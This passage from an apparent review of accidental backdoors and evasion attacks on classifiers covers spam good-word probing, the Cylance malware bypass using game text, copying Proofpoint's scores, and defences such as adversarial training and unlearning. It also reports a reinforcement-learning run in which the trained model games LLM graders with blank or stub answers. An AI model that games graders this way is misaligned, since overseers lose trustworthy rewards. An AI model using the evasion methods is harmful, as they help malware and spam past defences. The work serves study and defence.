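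Using a backdoor may also expose the attacker. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, nobody can feasibly compute the secret list from the finished model, so anyone who produces a working list almost certainly got it from whoever trained the model. They propose that honest trainers use this to prove a model is theirs. The same reasoning would incriminate a dishonest trainer, but only after an attack, and only if someone kept the inputs. An ordinary patch doesn't prove a link to the trainer, because anyone with a copy of the model could have found it by searching.

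## Attacks on classifiers in use

Searching a downloaded model can show that a trigger exists, but an attacker who targets a product also has to deal with other obstacles, such as hand-written rules, additional filters and frequent updates. Most published cases involve products that screen email or files, since these have to accept input from strangers.

### Good words in real spam

By August 2003, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that the trick was not working. Paul Graham, who had helped to popularise statistical spam filters, still had a filtering rate above 99.7% with his own. He had argued earlier that the most useful words for filtering, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for each recipient, so spammers cannot know them.

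In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), John Graham-Cumming describes two attacks he had tried by 2004 on POPFile, a free spam filter. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also included a web bug (a remote image that the recipient's mail program downloads) in each message so that he could tell when one had arrived. He used the words in those messages to train a second filter. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

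Some of these words were odd, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list thread about the experiment, one participant guessed that those two worked because the recipient had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. This supports Graham's point that good words are personal. Graham-Cumming called the second attack impractical, and a mail program that blocks remote images defeats it. Both attacks are exploratory in the terms used here, because neither relied on changing what POPFile had learned, though Graham-Cumming calls them "poisoning".

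Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter predicts how spammers will alter their messages and adjusts in advance. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that this work assumes the attacker knows the filter perfectly. In 2005, their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how much an attacker could do with far less knowledge.

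They trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A naive Bayes filter calculates each word's weight from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter and, in brackets, how many test messages the attacker had to send.

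| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common words on Usenet forums | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words that testing found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best good words that testing found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The second row shows the best result for each filter among four collections of English text. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spam messages already contained them.

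The testing method needs only the filter's verdicts:

1. The attacker takes a message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and turns the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold.
2. The attacker adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the message now passes, the word is good.
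3. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a spammy word as well and checks which good words still get the message through.

Suppose the barely blocked message scores +0.4 in the invented filter, which blocks any score above 0. Adding "agenda" (-1.5) lowers the score to -1.1, and adding a weaker good word (-0.6) lowers it to -0.2, so both words pass the second step. If the message also contains a spammy word worth +1.0, adding "agenda" still gets it through at -0.1, but adding the weaker word leaves it blocked at +0.8.

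The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but attackers could fool it more easily by testing messages against it. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31% less spam, partly by giving some words very large weights. Its strongest good word provided 63% of the change needed to get the median blocked spam message past the filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

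Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how many test messages it needs and how many emails it gets delivered. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. They attacked filters they had trained themselves, not Hotmail's own, and delivered no spam to anyone.

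To counter the attacks, Lowd and Meek added disguised spam, labelled as spam, to the training data and retrained the filters. The attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, but the retrained filters blocked about as much as the original filters had before the attacks. But the test apparently used the same word lists as the retraining, so a spammer with a new list might succeed again.

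The evidence that spammers used good words is better than the evidence that they poisoned filters. Graham saw spammers trying the trick, and Graham-Cumming quotes a filter vendor who wrote that such tricks had little success but still appeared very often. But Justin Mason (2008) wrote in the mailing-list thread *interesting paper* that he had not seen spammers use attacks like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Mason had co-written an earlier paper on a similar attack, so he knew what to look for, but this is one person's observation.

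### Malware disguised with text from a game

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which explains how its researchers, who describe themselves as "not AI experts", found a way to get malicious programs past an antivirus product from Cylance. The product used a neural network to decide whether a file was harmful.

They had a copy of the product, and some patents and public talks about how it worked. The product logged a score for each file, from -1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). They took the program apart and found the encrypted model and a function that let them score any file. The model turned each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings (pieces of text) in the file. Text is easy to add to a program, but most other features are hard to change without breaking the program.

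The researchers still had to find out which strings looked harmless. The product also had a list of a few dozen exceptions that could override the model. One was for an online game, which Skylight later identified as Rocket League. The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and appended the text to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The file's score rose from -852 to 999. They then removed every string that the model did not use, which left 60 kilobytes.

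In a test on 384 malicious files, adding this text several times made the product classify 340 of them (88.54%) as harmless. Skylight also ran some of the altered programs on machines that the product was protecting, and the product did not stop them.

Skylight guesses that the model at first mistook the game for malware, and that Cylance therefore added the exception and later retrained the model to classify the game correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the game scores -5 on its other features and needs a score above 0 to be classified as benign. Hardly any malware contains the game's text, so training can give 200 of its strings a weight of +0.05 each, which raises the game's score to +5 without causing errors on the training files. But appending the same strings to a malicious file that scores -8 raises its score to +2. The weakness arises even though the game is correctly labelled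 in the training data, because the model counts the game's text as evidence of harmlessness in any file that contains it.

Skylight later reported that text from other games, including Fortnite, worked just as well. An exception for one game cannot easily explain this. The model may have learned that text typical of games, or of the software libraries they share, indicates a harmless file.

SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass". The company's fuller reply appears in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. Cylance found in its own tests that the bypass worked 50% of the time. The company learned of the problem on the day Skylight published it. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb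 (2019) criticised Skylight for giving no warning. Three days later, Cylance released a patch that looked for tampering, made the model detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to find others. In September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Neither organisation reports that a criminal used it.

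### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint's email protection product wrote spam scores into the headers of messages. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and use the copy to learn to write emails that score well. The attacker did not need Proofpoint's weights or training data. The copy could be trained on numerical scores, whereas Chen and colleagues' imitation of GPT-3.5 had only ordinary answers to learn from.

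Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of the product were affected but disputes how much the attack could achieve. The copied number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a second engine that adapted to each recipient. An outsider could see the scores only if a customer's mail server bounced messages sent to non-existent addresses, which a recommended setting prevented. The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

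These are the vendor's own claims, and neither document gives the number of malicious emails that got through or mentions a victim. A copycat model may predict an interim score very well and still be of little help in getting a message delivered.

### A flaw in a whole method

In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, which covers all classifiers trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs can make such a classifier give any label they choose, and that this takes from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. The note's examples include eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution but recommended adversarial training and additional layers of defence. It notified no vendors because the note did not concern any particular product.

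The note's formal statement is less useful than its empirical claim that researchers keep finding small changes to an input that alter its label. Formally, the note states that an attacker can change the label of an input x by moving to some x′ that is closer than "some arbitrary ε". This is false if ε can be any distance, however small, because an input 1 unit from the decision boundary keeps its label under every change shorter than 1. If ε can be as large as the attacker needs, the statement is true of any classifier that can give more than one label.

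These vulnerabilities also don't seem to depend on gradient descent. Naive Bayes filters calculate their weights from word counts without it, and Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past one by adding only 29 words.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped write the note, ask in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* whether such a flaw should have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability in a product. They find that the rules permit it, because an algorithm gets a single number if nobody knows a secure way to use it. MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm, already has one.

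The practical objections are more serious:

- Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it.
- Many organisations must promptly fix every vulnerability that has a CVE number, but this one has no patch and would stay open indefinitely.
- Few vendors reveal how they trained their models, so a security team could not scan its systems for the flaw.
- Some models never receive input from an attacker.
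- Severity scores assume a reasonable worst case. For an algorithm that might steer a car, this gives the maximum of 10.0, whatever the actual use.

Several CERT/CC analysts therefore preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow" in ordinary software. One already existed for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes badly.

Spring and colleagues also consider giving CVE numbers to individual trained models, which would allow more specific advice. For example, if a printed T-shirt hides its wearer from a particular person detector, the detector's owner could switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a pattern. But they believe that every trained model is vulnerable to an attacker who knows its defences, so every published model would have an open CVE number.

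The two product cases suggest handling specific faults through reports and patches, and the general flaw through the category, which warns developers without implying that a repair exists. Cylance and Proofpoint each had an owner, a definite fault and something to change, and to that extent the usual process worked. Proofpoint's CVE number arose from exposed scores, which a customer can hide without retraining the classifier. A patch for a conventional bug can remove the faulty code, but blocking one set of strings leaves a classifier with thousands of other features that an attacker might use.

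### Graders that accept a blank answer

Developers also use language models as classifiers to grade answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. Developers can then use these labels as rewards to train another model with reinforcement learning.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in language models used as graders when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct.

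They then tested ten worthless responses on a range of graders. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were just the opening words of an answer, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often graders accepted these responses on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
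| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised grader) | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised grader) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The rates varied with the questions. On a second set, GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. General-Verifier accepted a blank space for 66.8% of the problems in a high-school mathematics collection, although its average in the table is low. Larger models were not reliably better, since Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. These figures may not apply to newer models.

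These responses work like triggers, and the right label is clear because a blank space is not a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Nobody outside the companies can rule out that the fault was planted, but its presence in models from several developers makes an accidental cause much more likely.

This case also caused documented damage, though only to a research project. The training process rewarded whatever the grader accepted, which exposed the weakness without anyone attacking the grader or looking for it.

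### How real attackers work

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers do not compute gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they combined knowledge from industry and universities and could not identify any attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders do not have the weights of these systems and cannot easily query the systems. Attackers also cannot freely change the features of network traffic, because the features depend on one another. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

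The attacks on products are consistent with this. Spammers guessed at good words, and Skylight had the complete Cylance model but succeeded by copying text from a game. The researchers also didn't need to keep their changes small, as most laboratory studies require. Spring and colleagues point out that an attacker who can write to a file can usually change it as much as they like. The changes must leave malware working and spam able to sell, but they don't have to be hard to notice.

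The failure to identify attackers who compute gradients is weak evidence that such attackers are rare, and even weaker evidence that attackers rarely evade classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a criminal can use trial and error instead of gradients, making random changes to a file and keeping those that help. An investigator who later found the altered file might be unable to tell which method produced it.

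The published record is biased in both directions. Researchers choose what to attack and publish their successes, which can make attacks look more common or more useful than they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It found that some were carried out by academics without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Criminals, however, have no reason to publish a method that works, and their victims may never notice it because a successful evasion triggers no alarm.

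Counting published cases therefore cannot show how often attackers exploit accidental weaknesses. Calculating a rate would require the number of attempts, successes and classifiers exposed to attack, and none of these accounts includes those figures. The cases do show that spammers tried adding good words to their messages, and that outsiders without special expertise in machine learning could find a serious weakness in a commercial product.

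These attacks may also require less skilled work than before. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes a researcher who ran a language model in a loop to map the detections, rules and models inside a security product. Skylight's researchers had done similar work by hand.

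## Trials of defences

Many defences against backdoors look for something an attacker added, such as altered training examples or neurons that serve only the trigger. With an accidental vulnerability, nothing was added, so a model retrained on vetted data can learn the same weakness again. Other defences change what a model learns or how it handles inputs. Several of these weakened natural triggers in trials, but each reduced accuracy, added computing time, or left some triggers working.

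### Looking for something foreign

Chen and colleagues tried five published defences on code models in which they had found natural triggers. Two of the defences filter the training data. Activation Clustering divides the examples into two groups according to how a model represents them internally, and discards the smaller group if its size suggests poisoning. KillBadCode discards examples that contain words whose removal makes code more predictable, because an inserted trigger tends to look out of place.

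DeCE acts during training and limits how strongly the model can fit a trigger. CodePurify checks inputs when the model is in use and replaces suspicious names. The fifth defence, unlearning, retrains a finished model on triggers that a search has found. The table shows how often natural triggers still worked in defect detection.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
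| Activation Clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Activation Clustering seems to have helped UniXcoder, even though there was no poison to remove. But it nearly doubled the triggers' success rate in CodeT5, and in code summarisation it raised the rate in all three models. Chen and colleagues tested the defended models only with triggers from the undefended ones, so the lower rates don't rule out new triggers in the retrained models.

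Tao and colleagues had similar results with images. They tested STRIP, which blends an incoming picture with many ordinary ones and checks how much the model's predictions vary. A planted trigger usually still determines the predicted label after blending, so predictions that hardly vary suggest a trigger. Natural triggers consist of features that the model also uses for ordinary pictures, and blending obscures these features. When STRIP was set to reject 1% of clean pictures, it caught more than four-fifths of the pictures with universal patches on only 4 of 20 ImageNet models. For patches aimed at a single class, it reached that rate on only one model.

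Fine-pruning fails for a related reason. It deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, because planted triggers often act through them, and then briefly retrains the model. Tao and colleagues searched pruned CIFAR-10 models for natural patches and found that they worked as well as patches did before pruning. Natural triggers use neurons that are also active on clean inputs, so pruning does not remove those neurons.

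### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) ].

Here θ denotes the model's weights, δ is the change to the input x, and ε is the largest change allowed. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Madry and colleagues introduced this min-max formulation and set the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value.

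Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. It moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the total change now exceeds the limit, it pulls the input back to the limit.
3. It repeats these steps several times, then updates the weights using the altered input and the correct label.

Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs about eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust image models, calls retraining earlier ImageNet models impractical when their makers did not publish the weights. Faster versions of adversarial training exist, but the toolkit's ResNet-50 was 6 and 9 percentage points more accurate under attack than models trained with two of them.

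The method can also lower ordinary accuracy, because it discourages the model from using features that are useful but fragile. In the invented example with two values per image, it would replace the fragile classifier, which is 99.97% accurate, with the robust one, which is 84% accurate.

To measure this drawback in real models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, using AutoAttack for the attacks.

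| Images and largest change | Models | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

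The last column is approximate. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one. Some robust models also had extra training data, which could hide part of the loss in accuracy.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark, from 2024, labels 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% without an attack. An attacker can raise the robust model's error rate from 6.4% to almost 25%, which is a larger increase than concentration of measure requires, judging by the half-space estimates.

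In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy on ImageNet under changes of 4/255. They trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images, so few developers could repeat the training.

Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower it. When more than 50 defended models were retested with AutoAttack, their accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than the original papers had reported. One cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but the model still misclassifies some inputs close to the originals.

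### Triggers in robust models

Models that resist small changes can still have natural triggers, because a trigger can be as visible as a sticker. Tao and colleagues searched five ResNet-50 models for patch triggers and for style triggers, which alter the look of a whole picture. The models had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, with different limits on the size of the changes made to the training images.

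With the smaller limits, patches still worked on more than 70% of images. The search failed to find a valid patch only at the largest limit, 5.0. That model's accuracy on ordinary images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary model. A patch counted as valid only if it was no larger than the injected patch used for comparison, so an attacker using a larger patch might still succeed.

The style triggers followed no clear pattern. Their success rate fell to 20% on the model trained with a limit of 1.0, whose ordinary accuracy was about 5 points below normal, but was 60% on the model trained with a limit of 3.0. Stronger adversarial training may have made the second model more dependent on overall style, or the search may have missed a better trigger for the first. One model per limit is too few to tell which explanation is right.

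### Guarantees and their limits

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label of a particular input. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and the most common label wins. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, which must be above one half, no change shorter than

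R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 99%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the same geometry as the concentration of measure theorems. The noisy copies form a normal distribution around the input, and 1% of them get other labels. Shifting the input shifts the whole distribution. This helps an attacker most if the points with other labels fill a half-space, and even then the attacker must shift the input by 2.33 standard deviations to raise the share of copies with other labels from 1% to 50%.

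Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against all changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Certifying each image required 100,000 noisy copies, because the probability that the classifier returns its most common label under noise has to be estimated by sampling.

A radius of this size does not protect against a visible patch. The natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found for VGG16 covers about 22 by 22 pixels, or 1,452 colour values. Changing each value by 0.5 gives a total change of length 0.5 × √1,452, or about 19. The radius of 1.16 would cover only a single pixel with the same contrast. More noise gives a larger radius, but even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample supports a radius of only about 3.8σ. A radius of 19 would therefore need a σ of about 5, and noise five times as large as the whole range of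 pixel values would completely obscure the picture.

Other certificates apply to patches. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), moves a mask across the picture until it has covered every possible position of the patch, then repeats the process with a second mask. If the model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under one mask can change the final answer. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

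When Tao and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to natural triggers, it certified 0.20% of images against patch triggers and none against three other types. They explain that some triggers spread over a large area, so a mask big enough to hide them also hides the subject. A second method, designed for faint universal perturbations, certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images against those but none against a natural patch. Each guarantee covers only the kind of change its proof assumes, and an attacker can use another kind.

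### Hardening and unlearning

Model hardening is adversarial training with triggers. During retraining, the developer repeatedly searches the current model for a trigger and adds it to training images, keeping their correct labels. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 model, once against patches and once against style changes, and measured the effect on six types of natural trigger.

| Natural trigger | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
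|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Dynamic | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Input-aware | 21.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0% |
| DFST (style) | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| *Accuracy on ordinary images* | *93.1%* | *91.0%* | *92.0%* |

Hardening lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Its protection against patches extended to the dynamic and input-aware triggers, whose success rates fell to about chance, but much less to style changes. The composite triggers are a poor test of any defence because they can replace half the picture. Hardening looks promising for the types of trigger that a developer thinks to include, but these results come from a single small-image model.

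Zhenting Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent both planted and natural backdoors during training. In *Training with More Confidence*, they argue that the neurons behind a backdoor separate the classes with a flat surface that extends across the inputs of all the affected classes, and that piecewise linear functions such as the ReLU make such surfaces possible. Their method steers training away from these surfaces. Compared with undefended models, it reduced the success rate of planted triggers by an average factor of about 55, but that of natural triggers by only 1.75. After such a reduction, a natural trigger that worked on 70% of inputs would still work on 40%.

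Unlearning had the best results in Chen and colleagues' trials. It inserts triggers found by a search into a small set of examples, then retrains the model to stop associating them with the attacker's target. The attacks' average success rates fell to about 3% in defect detection, 3.5% in summarising and under 2% in code repair. In code search, unlearning moved altered code from about 27% of the way down the results to 49%. Accuracy in defect detection hardly changed, but the models became slightly worse at code search, where a standard score for placing the right result near the top fell from about 82 to 79.

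These rates measure success with the triggers that the model had just unlearned, so they are the most favourable test of the method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before, and they showed that this search method tends to miss triggers. A stronger trial would test the repaired model on known triggers left out of the retraining, or search it again with a different method.

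*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is similarly cautious about planted triggers. It concludes that mitigation can reduce the threat, but that weaknesses may remain and nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. In one trial, the best version of a method that corrects neuron activity reduced the success rate of planted triggers to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The team had trained this method on examples of planted triggers, so it might not recognise natural ones.

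The programme's scoring did not test that. For a poisoned model, the score is the share of the trigger's success that a method removes, multiplied by the share of accuracy it preserves. For a clean model, the first factor is always 1, so a method could leave every natural trigger in place and still get a perfect score, as long as accuracy did not fall.

### Changing the data

Tao and colleagues suggest that more diverse training data, such as a large set of added unlabelled images, might reduce natural backdoors, but they did not test this. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest measured evidence. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to label 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, then included them in adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was more than 5 points above the best previous results. On images of house numbers, extra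 images without labels added 4 to 10 points, almost as much as the same images with their true labels. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can require more data than ordinary accuracy, but the gains came from combining extra data with adversarial training, which already aims at robustness.

More data did not reliably help models without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares CLIP models on pictures with damage such as blur and noise, using a score that rises with the severity of the damage. Among models of nearly the same design, two trained on collections of about 400 million images scored 28.9 and 24.8, one trained on a billion scored 21.7, and one trained on two billion scored 22.0. The choice of images therefore seems to matter as well as their number. Since nobody chose this damage to fool a particular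 model, the scores are weak evidence about attacks.

Training a model not to rely on a known shortcut has clearer benefits. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) studied a sentence-comparison task much like the one in which "nobody" acted as a trigger. They grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the model to do well on whichever group it handled worst, instead of on the average example. Across this task and two image tasks, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points, while average accuracy stayed high.

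This remedy requires the developer to know the shortcut and mark which examples contain it. A developer can do this for the word "nobody", but it is much harder for a patch of bluish pixels found by a search. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary examples, not on inputs that an attacker had altered.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that methods that made image classifiers ignore one misleading cue often made them depend more on another. A developer who balances the data for one trigger therefore needs to search the new model for other triggers, as well as checking that the old one has stopped working.

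### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers both planted and accidental weaknesses. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article separately lists inputs designed to cause mistakes ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

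A provider that proved nobody had tampered with the training data would therefore meet only part of the duty. A natural backdoor could fall under adversarial examples, because the attacker alters the input, or under model flaws, which the Act does not define. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so a provider could argue that a defence reduces accuracy too much for a particular use.

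The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it (*National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.
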